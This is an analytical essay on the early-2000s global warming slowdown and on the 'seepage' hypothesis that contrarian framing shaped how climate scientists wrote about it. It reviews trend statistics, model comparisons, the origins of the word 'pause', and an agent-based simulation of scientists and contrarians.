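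The calculation shows that 15-year trends vary widely, but it is weak evidence about how unusual the slow spell was. Forty-five years contain only three separate 15-year periods, so the 31 windows largely reuse the same data. Even the fast and slow windows share nine years, 1998–2006. Three independent periods, one of them the slow spell, are too few to show much about what is normal.

The rule is also demanding. A spell could be the slowest since 1970 and still not qualify, because an earlier spell had been unusually fast by a larger margin. The fast spell also had a well-known cause, the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo. The eruption cooled the planet for a couple of years, so a window starting in 1992 begins with unusually low temperatures, much as one starting in 1998 begins with unusually high ones. Climatologists had predicted that cooling before they could observe it, but they had no such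 ready explanation for the slow spell. That is a reason to study the slow spell more, and it has nothing to do with contrarians.

### The case for a real slowdown

In the commentary *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues, 2016), eleven climate scientists defended the claim that warming had slowed. A Climate Lab Book post of the same title describes the commentary as mainly a response to Karl and colleagues and to the 2016 article by Lewandowsky and colleagues. One of the eleven was Gregory Flato, first author of the IPCC chapter that contained the box on the hiatus. Another, Michael Mann, co-wrote the 2018 paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues on the models, so the dispute was not between two fixed camps.

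Fyfe and colleagues agreed that warming had not stopped and that words such as "stalled", "paused" and "hiatus" were unfortunate. They mainly objected to Karl and colleagues' comparison period, 1950–1999. From the 1950s to the 1970s, sulphate pollution, which reflects sunlight, roughly cancelled the warming from greenhouse gases, so recent warming looks normal beside an average that includes those years. Fyfe and colleagues preferred to compare with 1972–2001, when human influence on the climate grew fairly steadily, and found that warming was significantly slower in 2001–2014. Because their slow period starts in 2001, the heat of 1998 could not have lowered its trend. Their objection to the comparison period applies less to Lewandowsky and colleagues, whose main comparison also began around 1970.

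They also had physical evidence. Satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere, which cover nearly the whole globe and do not depend on ships or buoys, showed slower warming too, although they have large uncertainties of their own. Researchers had also found a plausible mechanism. Stronger trade winds had come with cooler surface water in the tropical Pacific, in a pattern that lasts for decades, and a series of small volcanic eruptions and a weak sun had added to the cooling.

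But the preferred baseline has the opposite problem from the one it replaced. Fyfe and colleagues themselves say that natural influences sped up warming in 1972–2001 and slowed it in the early 2000s, so the difference between the two periods is partly due to those influences. The surface did warm more slowly in the later period, and climatologists would want to explain why, but this gives no reason to think that the underlying greenhouse warming had weakened. In work cited by RealClimate (2017), Grant Foster and Rahmstorf subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the main temperature records and found steady warming.

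### Choosing the slowest years

In 2018 Risbey and colleagues tested for the slowdown again, using both current data and the versions that researchers had at the time. They criticized earlier work on two statistical grounds.

The warming trend after 1998 depends partly on where the trend line starts. Researchers who fit one line to 1970–1998 and a separate line to 1998–2012 let the second start at any height. In HadCRUT3, it starts well above the end of the first, so together the lines show a sudden jump in temperature followed by a flat spell. Hardly anyone who wrote about the flat spell mentioned the jump. If the lines have to meet, the second can't start from the 1998 peak, and its slope is much steeper. Risbey and colleagues applied this condition and found that the trend since 1998 was at least 0.1 °C per decade in every record, including HadCRUT3, whichever end year they used.

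The other complaint is that researchers picked the period because it was slow and then tested it as if they had picked it at random. Someone who searches a long series of coin tosses for the worst run of tails will find one that looks suspicious, even if the coin is fair. Lewandowsky and colleagues measured this effect in their 2018 paper, using artificial temperature series with no real slowdown relative to the models. The test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as it should, when they chose a 15-year trend at random, but nearly half the time when they chose the lowest one in the series. In the published papers they examined, 54% of the trends presented as a pause were the lowest of their length since modern warming began.

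Risbey and colleagues corrected for this by simulation. They fitted a line to the warming before the supposed pause and measured how widely the yearly temperatures scattered around it. Then they generated 1,000 artificial series with the same steady trend and random scatter, and counted how many contained a stretch, at any point, that was as long as the pause and had a lower trend. They would have called the pause unusual if fewer than 5% of the series had such a stretch.

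With current data, the slowdown in warming after 1998 was never statistically significant. With the data available at the time, a few periods in the Met Office's record reached significance, at odds of about 1 in 20 to 1 in 25, but only if the trend lines did not have to meet. Risbey and colleagues judged this weak evidence because they had tested many periods and the neighbouring ones looked ordinary. They added that it was unclear whether Fyfe and colleagues had allowed for either problem.

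The correction for selection is sound, and many of the earlier papers needed it, but it changes the question to whether steady warming plus ordinary scatter would produce such a slow spell sooner or later. The simulation shows that it easily could. That does not contradict Fyfe and colleagues' claim that the surface warmed more slowly in those years because of what the Pacific was doing. A slow spell that was likely to happen eventually still happened, and it can have a physical cause. With so few years of data, the test would also miss a modest change in the underlying rate, so its failure to find one is not strong evidence that there was none.

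*Reconciling controversies about the 'global warming hiatus'* (Medhaug, Stolpe and colleagues, 2017) attributed the disagreement largely to different definitions, datasets and periods. Risbey and colleagues thought this too generous, because it treated conclusions from incomplete statistics and faulty data as equally valid. They are right about the claim that warming stopped, which doesn't hold under any reasonable choice of definition, dataset and period. But whether warming slowed does depend on the definition. Medhaug and Fischer wrote in Sonnenseite that as the evidence for "no warming" declined, people redefined the hiatus as warming slower than before, or slower than in the models. By 2017, they wrote, little evidence remained for a hiatus even under those definitions.

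Richard Betts of the Met Office told the Science Media Centre (2018) that the two 2018 papers contained useful analysis of temperature trends, but he objected to the papers' open accusation that climate scientists had confused the public and held back climate policy.

### Did temperatures fall behind the models?

The strongest evidence that something needed explaining was the IPCC's finding that 111 of 114 climate model runs showed faster warming than was observed over 1998–2012. The IPCC suggested three possible causes: internal variability, wrong assumptions about outside influences such as volcanoes, and models that responded too strongly to greenhouse gases. The last would have been important because it could mean less future warming than the models projected.

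Many researchers compared the observations with the average of all the models, which is misleading. El Niños occur at different times in different runs, so they largely cancel out in the average. The real climate should fluctuate about as much as a single run. Similarly, the average of a hundred dice is always close to 3.5, but a single die showing a 2 isn't evidence that it is faulty. Fyfe and colleagues report that in 10 of 262 runs the Pacific happened to be in the same phase as in reality, and these runs reproduced the slow warming. Other researchers found that runs with such a pause warmed as much by the end of the century as the rest.

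This does not fully explain the IPCC's figure, because 111 of 114 already comes from comparing single runs with observations. If only three runs warmed as slowly as the real world, either the slow warming was an unlikely chance event or something else was wrong, and researchers found several problems. The modellers had assumed too much sunlight and too little volcanic dust for the years after 2000. The comparison also used different measures of temperature. The observations combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea, whereas the usual figure from the models was the air temperature everywhere, and in the models the air over the sea warms a little faster than the water. Cowtan and colleagues showed in 2015 that treating the models in the same way as HadCRUT4 removed about a quarter of the gap for 2009–2013. The missing Arctic readings and the buoys accounted for more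 of the gap.

After all the corrections, Lewandowsky and colleagues found no discernible gap between models and observations. They then repeated the analysis for each year from 2007 to 2016, using only the data and model projections available at the time. The mismatch looked statistically significant only between 2011 and 2013, and only when they did not correct for having picked a slow period. In 2013, during that window, the IPCC finished the volume that compared models with observations. Of the 50 papers on the mismatch that Lewandowsky and colleagues examined, 31 studied a period that ended in one of those three years.

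There are good reasons to trust the corrections, even though so many of them brought the models and observations closer together. That pattern could reflect bias, because scientists look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them, and if they stop looking once it no longer does, they will tend to confirm what they expected. But researchers had described both the Arctic gap and the buoy problem by 2008, before most of the literature on the pause existed, and independent groups using different methods reached similar results for the Arctic. One correction, an update to greenhouse gas levels, moved the models further from observations by making their projections slightly warmer.

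This history doesn't fully support either side of the argument about seepage. The IPCC's chapter on the models mentioned neither of the two known faults in the temperature records, and so gave the mismatch between models and observations more weight than it should have. But scientists found several of the faults on the modelling side because they took the mismatch seriously and tried to explain it.

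### The IPCC's later verdict and the years since

In its 2021 sixth assessment report, the IPCC treated the slower surface warming of 1998–2012 as real but temporary. It attributed the slowdown to internal variability, especially in the Pacific, and to changes in the sun and volcanic activity, which together partly offset the warming from human activity. It also noted that improved records gave a higher trend for those years than its fifth report had, and that all the updated estimates fell within the range of the newer models. The oceans kept gaining heat throughout. This matters because the top 3.5 metres of the sea hold as much heat as the entire atmosphere, as BuzzFeed reported from the review by Medhaug and colleagues.

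The IPCC thus agreed with Fyfe and colleagues that there was a slowdown, and with Lewandowsky and colleagues that it did not cast doubt on greenhouse warming. The choice of word matters for the seepage hypothesis. "Pause" and "hiatus" described the data poorly, even the data scientists had in 2013, unless a writer explained that they meant something milder. "Slowdown" was a fair description, and a climatologist who used it was not repeating a contrarian's mistake. Treating the slowdown as a challenge to greenhouse theory went well beyond the evidence, though the comparison with the models briefly made it seem reasonable to ask whether it was one.

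Temperatures have since risen quickly. Every year from 2015 to 2025 was warmer than any year before 2015, and 2024, the hottest of them, was about 1.5 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Climatologists now debate whether warming has accelerated. A straight line through NASA's yearly values from 1998 to 2025 rises by roughly 0.25 °C per decade, even though it starts in the hot year that contrarians preferred as a starting point. But the period ends with three exceptionally hot years, which raise the trend much as the heat of 1998 lowered trends calculated earlier.

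## Whether climate scientists took over the contrarians' framing

Both sides agree that many climate scientists called the period of slower warming after 1998 a "pause" or a "hiatus". They disagree about how much else scientists adopted along with these words, and whether either the words or the interest in that period came from contrarians.

### Counting the papers

Risbey and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed climate articles that mentioned a pause or hiatus in global temperature in the title or abstract, and found 224 published up to 2016. The yearly number rose steeply from 2013. Only 90 of the articles gave a start date, an end date and the name of a temperature record, the minimum needed to check the claim. Among those 90, the pause's start date ranged from 1995 to 2004 and its length from about 10 to 20 years. Most early papers used the terms to mean that warming had stopped, while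 later ones often meant that it had slowed. Many articles tried to explain the pause without presenting their own evidence for it.

It is odd that climate scientists wrote so much about a "pause" in warming without agreeing on its dates. But the count of 224 papers includes some that attacked the idea, so it is an upper limit on the number affected by seepage. Lewandowsky and his co-authors also treat two special issues of *Nature* journals in early 2014 as a sign that the frame had caught on, but these included criticism too. In *Nature Climate Change*, Sonia Seneviratne and colleagues called the term misleading and showed that hot extremes over land had continued to increase. In the same issue, the media researcher Maxwell Boykoff criticised the press coverage.

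In their 2016 article, Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledged Seneviratne's paper and a few others as exceptions. They wrote that "the majority" of the roughly 40 papers they knew of took the pause to be meaningful, but they did not say how large the majority was. To check this, a reader would have to classify the papers from scratch.

### "Despite" rising greenhouse gases

Their stronger evidence is a set of eight quotations, mostly from the opening paragraphs of papers. Matthew England and colleagues wrote in 2014 that despite rising greenhouse gases the surface temperature "has remained more or less steady since 2001". Virginie Guemas and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, despite continued emissions, the surface temperature "paused its rise during the 2000–2010 period". Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie made the strongest statement, also in 2013. They described temperatures as flat since 2000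 and wrote that this was "challenging the prevailing view that anthropogenic forcing causes climate warming".

The word "despite" makes sense only if one expected temperature to rise in step with greenhouse gases, and climatologists had long known that it doesn't. The IPCC explained in its first report, in 1990, that natural variability could add to or subtract from human-made warming. According to Lewandowsky's reply to critics on Shaping Tomorrow's World, James Risbey, a co-author of the seepage paper, recalled that colleagues used to find the idea that the two rise in lockstep "laughable". Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that such papers instead open by saying that decadal fluctuations have always interrupted the greenhouse trend, and that the paper explains the latest one.

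An opening like that would have been more accurate but duller, and the dullness may be most of the explanation. Researchers who want space in a leading journal usually begin with a puzzle and then solve it. Kosaka and Xie explained theirs by cool water in the tropical Pacific, and England and colleagues expected rapid warming to resume. Neither paper concluded that greenhouse theory was flawed.

One of the eight quotations is harder to dismiss. Francisco Estrada and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the attribution of warming to human activity "remains less clear", particularly because of the apparent slowdown. A decade of slow warming did not justify that claim about the strength of the evidence. A much weaker example comes from Benjamin Santer and colleagues, who wrote only that warming had been slower since 1998 than before. Lewandowsky and colleagues list their paper among those that make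 the pause a problem for science, but elsewhere in the same article praise it for putting "pause" in quotation marks. If they can cite one paper as an example of both, classifying the other 200 would not be straightforward.

Richard Betts of the Met Office asked whether there was any evidence that climate scientists actually thought the slowdown in warming challenged the fundamentals of greenhouse warming. He did not think there was. Lewandowsky replied with several of these quotations, as evidence that scientists framed it as a fundamental challenge "(even if they don't actually believe that)". With that qualification he conceded a lot, because the strong form of the hypothesis was that scientists had come to doubt their own conclusions. An opening sentence that its author doesn't believe is evidence only for the weak form.

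There is a little evidence for the strong form. Lewandowsky and colleagues mention a minority of researchers who inferred from the pause that the climate may be less sensitive to greenhouse gases than previously thought. They cite two examples, a scientific paper by Alexander Otto and colleagues and a *Wall Street Journal* article by Judith Curry. But estimating sensitivity from recent temperatures is an ordinary use of data, and a run of years with slow warming should lower the estimate somewhat. It would be seepage only if researchers lowered their estimates more than the data warranted, and two citations cannot show that.

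### What became of the German objection

The German government's comment on the word "hiatus", which Lewandowsky and colleagues reprint in full, has become a standard example of seepage because it seems to show the IPCC insisting on a contrarian term after a warning. The high-priority comment was on the Summary for Policymakers, but it located the word in "the underlying report" and the technical summary. The final Summary for Policymakers never uses "hiatus" and refers to a reduction in the surface warming trend. The word remained in the technical summary and the chapters, where the scientists controlled the wording.

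The scientists knowingly kept the word in their own part of the report. This fits poorly with the idea that seepage happens without scientists noticing. They may have thought that a defined term could do no harm, or not wanted to change a word throughout a long report at a late stage. Or they may have heard it so often that Germany's objection struck them as pedantic, which would be seepage after all. The comment proves that a careful reader could see the problem in 2013, but it doesn't show why the scientists disagreed.

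### The fast years that nobody named

Lewandowsky and his co-authors rest their case mainly on an asymmetry. Warming from 1992 to 2006 was further above the long-term rate than warming in the "hiatus" was below it. In a passage of their 2015 paper quoted in the blogger Sou's *Seeps and SCAMS Part III* (2015), they reason that anyone applying the logic of the pause in 2006 or 2007 would have found a crisis of the opposite kind. The journals should then have been "replete with articles" trying to reconcile the fast warming with the models. To their knowledge, this did not happen.

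The climatologist Stefan Rahmstorf, who praised the seepage paper, supplied a partial exception. He and his colleagues had noted the rapid warming in *Science* in 2007 and listed natural variability within the climate system as the first likely reason. But they discussed it only briefly, so the slow years did get special treatment by comparison.

Betts replied that climatologists had studied short-term variability a great deal in the 1990s. He also thought it obvious why nobody had written many papers about the warming after 1992, since the planet was recovering from the Pinatubo eruption and the rise surprised no one. Lewandowsky pointed out that Betts had wrongly assumed the paper meant 1992–1998. It dealt with fifteen-year periods, the fastest-warming of which ended around 2007, and neither Pinatubo nor the 1998 El Niño readily explained all of them. Lewandowsky was right about what the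 paper had claimed, which was not that variability went unstudied, only that nobody had treated fast warming as a problem for the theory.

Betts's point about surprise still holds after the correction, though. In the commentary by Fyfe and colleagues, fifteen-year trends in the climate-model average peak at about the same time as those in the observations, because the models include the eruption. The models therefore led people to expect some of the fast warming in 1992–2006, but not warming as slow as what occurred after 1998. Trends that depart from a straight line by similar amounts can differ from a forecast by very different amounts, and researchers write papers in response to departures from the forecast.

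According to the journalist Ed King, in *Are climate scientists cowed by sceptics?*, Betts also argued from experience that British scientists, who talked freely about the pause, were not reluctant to discuss severe warming. He cited papers and conferences on a world more than 4 °C hotter. He thought that British politicians and the public valued climate research more than those of any other country did, and suspected that seeing scientists be objective about the pause might have made the public trust them more. Lewandowsky agreed with some of what Betts said about the research climate but replied that none of it bore on seepage. The point about severe warming does bear on it, because if attacks made scientists generally timid, they ought to be reluctant to discuss 4 °C, and by Betts's account they were not. However, a scientist may speak boldly about 2080 and still describe the past decade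 in a contrarian's terms, so Betts's evidence does not count against the weak form of the hypothesis.

### Who first wrote "pause"

The case for seepage also depends on whether the terms "pause" and "hiatus" came from contrarians. The 2015 seepage paper called the framing "demonstrably created by contrarians", but Betts complained in the comments on Sou's post that the paper contained "no tracking" of the terms through the literature or the blogs. Amelia Sharman (2015) independently raised the same objection in *The impact of controversy on the production of scientific knowledge*. She found "no traceable evidence" that the terms had begun outside academia and then entered scientific papers.

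In their 2016 article, Lewandowsky and colleagues repeated that the meme "demonstrably originated" with contrarians, citing Boykoff's *Media discourse on the climate slowdown* (2014). Boykoff searched the headlines and opening paragraphs of 50 news sources in 20 countries over the ten years to December 2013. He looked for "climate change" or "global warming" together with "pause" or "hiatus", then read the results to remove irrelevant ones. Coverage was sporadic for years and rose sharply in 2013.

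That is good evidence about newspapers, but it doesn't show where scientists got their vocabulary, because Boykoff did not search the scientific literature. In his account, influence runs in both directions. He named Carter's 2006 article as an early example of the story, but he also wrote that active peer-reviewed research had "fuelled" the media discussion, and mentioned James Hansen and Kevin Trenberth, two of the best-known mainstream climate scientists.

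Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham, tried to trace the word "pause". For *The pause* (Nerlich, 2015), she searched a database of scientific articles and another of English-language news. Carter had written that warming "stopped", as had David Whitehouse in the *New Statesman* in 2007, but neither used "pause". The earliest relevant scientific uses she found date from 2009 and 2010, apart from a little-noticed 2004 Russian paper that predicted a future pause.

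"Hiatus" has a similar history. In September 2009, the Met Office press release *Global warming set to continue* announced a study which found that warming stalls in about one decade in eight in climate simulations. The press release called such a stall "a single-decade hiatus in warming". The table lists these uses alongside later ones that Nerlich found.

| Date | Who | Word |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Carter, *Daily Telegraph* | stopped |
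| 2007 | Whitehouse, *New Statesman* | stopped |
| September 2009 | Met Office press release | hiatus |
| October 2009 | Richard Kerr, news report in *Science* | pause |
| 2010 | Chinese climate researchers, journal article | pause |
| January 2012 | Benny Peiser of the Global Warming Policy Foundation, *Daily Mail* | pause |
| 2013 | Met Office report; IPCC | pause; hiatus |

Nerlich found the phrase "pause in global warming" in three news items in 2010, one in 2011, 23 in 2012, 138 in 2013 and 147 in 2014. Most were in the *Daily Mail*. This evidence suggests that scientists and science writers used the word first, and that Peiser, whose organisation disputes mainstream climate policy, took it from them or from common use. The evidence is thin. Nerlich called it two days' work, and she did not search the blogs where much of the argument took place or chart "hiatus" in any detail. An earlier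 contrarian use may well exist, but nobody has demonstrated that the word began with contrarians, so "demonstrably" is too strong.

Kerr's report in *Science*, which Nerlich quotes, described bloggers "having a field day" with a decade of apparent stagnation, and climate researchers "beginning to answer back" in peer-reviewed journals. Kerr wrote that the pause was real enough, but temporary. Judging by its title, the Met Office study was one of these answers. Contrarians had asked whether the past decade's temperatures falsified climate predictions, and the scientists concluded that they did not.

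This suggests a modified version of the hypothesis, in which contrarians raised the question and scientists supplied the vocabulary for discussing it. Carter's claim that warming had "stopped" was false, and a scientist looking for a milder word might choose "pause", which implies that warming will resume. But "pause" also implies that warming had ceased. Nerlich describes how easily readers go from thinking that something has paused to thinking that it has stopped, and then that it no longer matters.

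In October 2009, within weeks of the Met Office release, other climate scientists answered the same claim on RealClimate without conceding any of it. They wrote that the past decade's warming was entirely consistent with the expected 0.2 °C per decade plus natural variability, and was no different in this respect from the two decades before. Both groups thought greenhouse warming was continuing and were replying to the same opponents, but only the Met Office group gave the slow decade a name. Contrarian pressure alone doesn't explain the difference.

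### Reporters at the IPCC press conference

When the IPCC presented the first part of its fifth report in Stockholm in September 2013, the scientists wanted to talk about how certain they were that humans were warming the climate. Reporters instead asked "question after question" about the pause, according to an article excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

Greg Hollin and Warren Pearce, two social scientists at Nottingham, argued in *Tension between scientific certainty and meaning complicates communication of IPCC reports* (2015) that the speakers had contradicted themselves. To make the IPCC's certainty mean something to the public, the speakers had pointed to recent short-term rises in temperature. When journalists asked about the pause, which was about as short, the speakers said such periods were too short to matter. Hollin and Pearce called this predicament a "certainty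 trap".

Peter Jacobs and several colleagues published a critical comment in the same journal. The argument continued under a post on the blog Making Science Public, *Methodological clarity required when publishing social science in natural science journals* (Pearce and Hollin, 2015). Critics there, including a co-author of the journal comment, objected that the speakers had not dismissed the slowdown. The journal's referees had also been divided. According to Pearce and Hollin, one was unsure whether their reply deserved publication, and another thought they should ignore Jacobs and colleagues.

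The charge of incoherence depends on what the speakers meant by recent warming. Calling the last decade the warmest on record compares it with every earlier decade, so that claim draws on more than a century of data. Saying that warming paused describes the trend within those fifteen years, which is much less certain. A scientist can consistently rely on the first claim and distrust the second. But few viewers would have worked that out during a press conference, and Hollin and Pearce were right that "the warmest decade" and "fifteen years is too short" sound contradictory together.

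The episode is mixed evidence for the seepage hypothesis. Reporters asked IPCC scientists loaded questions about the hiatus in front of the world's press, and the scientists resisted the premise, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But the reporters hadn't invented the subject, since the scientists' own report contained a long box that defined and discussed the hiatus.

### Whether surprise is explanation enough

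The main alternative to the seepage hypothesis is that scientists study whatever departs from their expectations. Betts told the Science Media Centre in 2018 that when scientists see an interesting phenomenon, they should investigate it. Ed Hawkins of the University of Reading, a co-author of the commentary by Fyfe and colleagues, wrote that the reason for all this research had "always been about the divergence" between simulations and observations, and never really about the size of the trend. He argued that scientists would have had to do all the same work if the world had been warming at a rapid 0.3 °C per decade while the models projected 0.5 °C.

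Hawkins's hypothetical is persuasive, but his account of the history doesn't fit the record very well. Risbey and colleagues found that scientists at first defined the pause by the observations alone, and brought in the comparison with models later. None of the eight quotations that Lewandowsky and colleagues collected mentions a model. Seven contrast rising greenhouse gases, or their warming effect, with temperatures that failed to keep up. A reader of Hawkins's post remembered the same contrast from contrarian blogs, where people plotted carbon dioxide and temperature on one graph. Lewandowsky and colleagues had a case to argue when they selected the quotations. Still, if the divergence from the models had been the whole motive, one would expect some of the quoted papers to have opened with it.

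The timing of the publications does not show which explanation is right. Their number rose steeply from 2013, just after the gap between models and observations had become hard to ignore and just after the *Daily Mail* had made the pause famous. In a 2014 article excerpted by PLOS, Hawkins and colleagues linked the rise in Google searches for "global warming pause" from March 2013 to articles in the *Mail Online* and *The Economist*. A climatologist who began a paper that spring could have been responding to the gap, to the press coverage, or to both, or could have noticed that the editors of *Nature* were interested in the subject.

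Fashion among scientists deserves more weight as an explanation for research on the pause than either side gives it. Risbey and colleagues begin their review with a remark about polywater, a supposed new form of water that many competent chemists believed in during the 1960s but that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. They evidently meant it as a warning about the pause, but no contrarians were attacking chemistry at the time. Scientists can publish many papers about something that doesn't exist simply because other scientists are doing it, so the number of papers on the pause is weak evidence for outside pressure.

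"Seepage" is fairly generous about the researchers' motives. In another passage that Sou quotes, it says that if anything besides curiosity drove the research on the pause, it was probably "a desire to rebut contrarian talking points". On that reading, contrarians did affect what climatologists worked on. Sou regards this as a harm in itself, because it took researchers away from better questions. It may have, but the work also exposed faults in the temperature records and in the models' assumptions about the sun and volcanoes.

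### The heat since 2023

If scientists respond to surprise in either direction, they should also write about sudden heat. The global temperature in 2023 broke the previous annual record by a wide margin, and 2024 was hotter still. Gavin Schmidt, the director of NASA's climate institute in New York, wrote in *Nature* in March 2024 that climate models could not explain the heat of 2023 and that the planet might be in "uncharted territory". Researchers soon published competing explanations. They examined El Niño, a loss of low clouds, the 2022 eruption of an underwater volcano near Tonga, and the switch to cleaner shipping fuel, which removed some of the pollution that reflects sunlight.

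The response to the 2023 record looks very much like the response to the slow years, including the public worry that the models had missed something. It counts against any general rule that climate scientists ignore warming that is too fast, but it gives less support to those who dispute the asymmetry in the earlier period. The 2023 record was an abrupt jump that was hard to overlook, while the fast warming up to 2006 was a gradual excess that someone had to calculate. By 2023, climatologists had also spent a decade arguing about whether they had neglected fast warming. Comparing the two sets of papers properly would require counting the recent ones by the same rules that Risbey and colleagues used for the pause.

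The standard of proof may reveal more than the number of papers. James Hansen argued early on that global warming had accelerated, but other well-known climatologists, including Michael Mann, disagreed. In 2024, Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues tested the temperature records and found that a recent surge was not yet statistically detectable. Foster and Rahmstorf then removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, a method they had used years earlier to show that warming had continued steadily through the supposed pause. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, first circulated in 2025, they found that the adjusted temperatures rose faster after 2015 than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945.

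Climatologists argued at length over whether they could call the recent warming an acceleration, and some held out for statistical significance. Many of those who wrote about the pause had simply assumed there was one. This difference may be seepage, with scientists demanding more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one. Equally, scientists may have taken more care because a careless word had embarrassed them before. Foster and Rahmstorf were the most clearly consistent, applying much the same method to both periods and accepting the results, which were steady warming in the earlier period and faster warming in the recent one.

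### The Energy Department's report of 2025

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five authors, including Judith Curry, who were known for disputing mainstream findings. The review questioned the reliability of climate models and argued that warming would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed. At the time, the Trump administration was proposing to withdraw the government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for regulating them.

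More than 85 scientists answered the government's document within about five weeks, in a joint review of over 400 pages organised by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers. They went through it chapter by chapter and accused its authors of picking evidence selectively and misrepresenting the research they cited. They did not treat its claims as interesting puzzles. In September, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, instead reviewed the evidence on greenhouse gases in its own order and concluded that their harm to health and welfare was beyond scientific dispute.

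Neither group adopted the contrarians' framing, but Dessler and Kopp's contributors did let the contrarians set the agenda. A chapter-by-chapter rebuttal has to cover the topics the other side chose, at whatever length it takes to correct the errors. The Academies avoided this, but left many individual claims unanswered as a result.

This was an easy test of seepage to pass, however, because the scientists knew who their opponents were and had set out to refute them. Dessler also knew the danger, having publicly welcomed the seepage paper ten years earlier. Lewandowsky and his co-authors were worried about a less visible case, in which scientists focused on, say, the Pacific Ocean begin an ordinary research paper with a familiar phrase. Evidence of seepage from the 2025 report would be papers on rainfall or crop yields, published some years later, that open with one of its claims as though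 it were a puzzle climatology had to solve.

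## A simulation of contrarians inside a scientific community

It is hard to find out what climate scientists would have concluded without contrarians, because nobody can rerun the past few decades. In 2019, Lewandowsky and colleagues tried to get around this with an agent-based model, a computer program in which many simulated individuals, or agents, follow simple rules and influence one another. Each agent consists of little more than a few settings and a probability that represents its belief in human-caused climate change. They ran the model with and without contrarians and compared the results.

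### How an agent's belief changes

The simulation has 1,000 agents, who start in 1950 with a belief of 1%. Every simulated year, each agent adds the latest global temperature to the ones it remembers and fits a straight line to them. The slope of that line, β, is the trend in °C per year. The agent converts it into a likelihood ratio, a number that expresses how strongly the evidence favours a hypothesis over its opposite:

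likelihood ratio = 10^(β − S)

S is the agent's bias. If S is zero, a warming trend gives a ratio above 1, a flat trend gives exactly 1 and a cooling trend gives less than 1. If S is positive, the agent treats any warming as smaller than it is. The agent then multiplies its odds by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A belief of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. Suppose temperatures are rising by 0.017 °C a year, roughly the real rate since 1970. An unbiased agent multiplies its odds by 10^0.017, or about 1.04, which raises its belief from 1% to 1.04%. An agent with the bias that Lewandowsky and colleagues gave contrarians, S = 0.015, multiplies its odds by 10^0.002, or about 1.005, so it needs eight or nine updates to move as far as the unbiased agent moves in one. If temperatures are flat, the unbiased agent's belief doesn't change, while the contrarian's odds fall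 by about 3%.

After looking at the data, the agents exchange slopes in five rounds. In each round, every agent receives one slope from a randomly chosen communicator and updates as if it had calculated that slope itself. In the experiments that mix the two groups, scientists have no bias and use the last 15 years of NASA's temperature record, while contrarians have the bias and use only the last three years of HadCRUT4.

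Lewandowsky and colleagues call their agents rational and Bayesian, but only the second equation comes from Bayes' theorem. A true likelihood ratio compares the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true with their probability if it is false. It would give a three-year trend much less weight than an equally steep 30-year trend, because short trends vary so much by chance, but the model gives both the same weight. The model's ratios also depend on the unit of measurement. The same warming written as 0.17 °C per decade would give 1.48 instead of 1.04.

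The five rounds of communication are also odd. All the simulated scientists use the same temperature record and the same number of years, so they all get the same slope. A message from one scientist contains nothing new, but the scientist who receives it counts it as new evidence. With fewer rounds, the scientists would take longer to reach the same conclusion from the same temperatures.

Modellers deliberately simplify to make it easier to understand what produces the results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* explains. But the rules here are so arbitrary that the dates when the agents become convinced mean little. The differences between runs with and without contrarians are more informative.

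### Agreement without contrarians

The first experiment had only unbiased scientists, who used the last 3, 10, 15 or 30 years of data. By about 2000 they were virtually certain of climate change, regardless of how many years of data or which temperature record they used. Their belief fluctuated more with three-year trends, and rose faster with NASA's record than with HadCRUT4, which has gaps in the Arctic.

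Lewandowsky and colleagues compared this rise with the IPCC's successive reports and found that the reports' statements matched the simulated beliefs well, though they did not regard this as a quantitative test. In 1990 the IPCC thought that an unequivocal detection of greenhouse warming was unlikely for a decade or more, and by 2007 it called warming "unequivocal". The match counts slightly against the seepage hypothesis. The real IPCC worked among many contrarians, while the simulated scientists had none, so if contrarians had delayed agreement, the IPCC should have lagged behind the simulation. However, the match is weak evidence either way because the simulated dates are so arbitrary.

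The second experiment tested what keeps an agent unconvinced. Agents that looked at only 3, 5 or 10 years of data still came to accept climate change if they had no bias, but with a bias of S = 0.015 they never did. That bias cancels most of the evidence because it is close to the real rate of warming since 1970 in °C per year.

### Agreement with contrarians

In the third experiment, Lewandowsky and colleagues made 3%, 10% or 20% of the agents contrarians. They also varied how many of the 100 communicators were contrarians, so that the contrarians' share of messages was equal to their share of the population, double that share, or half of all messages. The table gives the contrarians' share of messages in each of the nine conditions and the effect on the scientists, compared with a run without contrarians.

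| Contrarians among agents | Messages in proportion | Messages doubled | Half of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3%: almost no effect | 6%: some delay | 50%: delay, clear in the "pause" years |
| 10% | 10%: some delay | 20%: delay, clear in the "pause" years | 50%: delay, clear in the "pause" years |
| 20% | 20%: delay, clear in the "pause" years | 40%: delay, clear in the "pause" years | 50%: delay, clear in the "pause" years |

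The scientists eventually became certain in all nine conditions, though contrarians delayed this in eight of them. This is weaker evidence than eight separate results would be, because the nine conditions contain only six different tests. Scientists in the model respond to the messages they receive, regardless of how many contrarians are in the population, and contrarians sent 3%, 6%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 50% of the messages.

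The sizes of the effects are unsurprising because each simulated scientist receives five messages a year. With 3% contrarians, it hears from one about once every seven years, and with 20%, about once a year.

The weight this result deserves depends on what share of contrarians is realistic. Surveys and literature reviews put contrarians at no more than 3% of practising climate scientists, and at 3% the model shows almost no seepage. Lewandowsky and colleagues consider that condition too conservative because it leaves out bloggers, think tanks and opinion writers. They cite research finding that more than half of the coverage in leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002 balanced scientific and contrarian views, and that 17% of media articles on climate change cited contrarians in 2011–12. They admit that it is hard to quantify how much such contrarians influence scientists, and they do not say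 which of the other eight conditions is most realistic.

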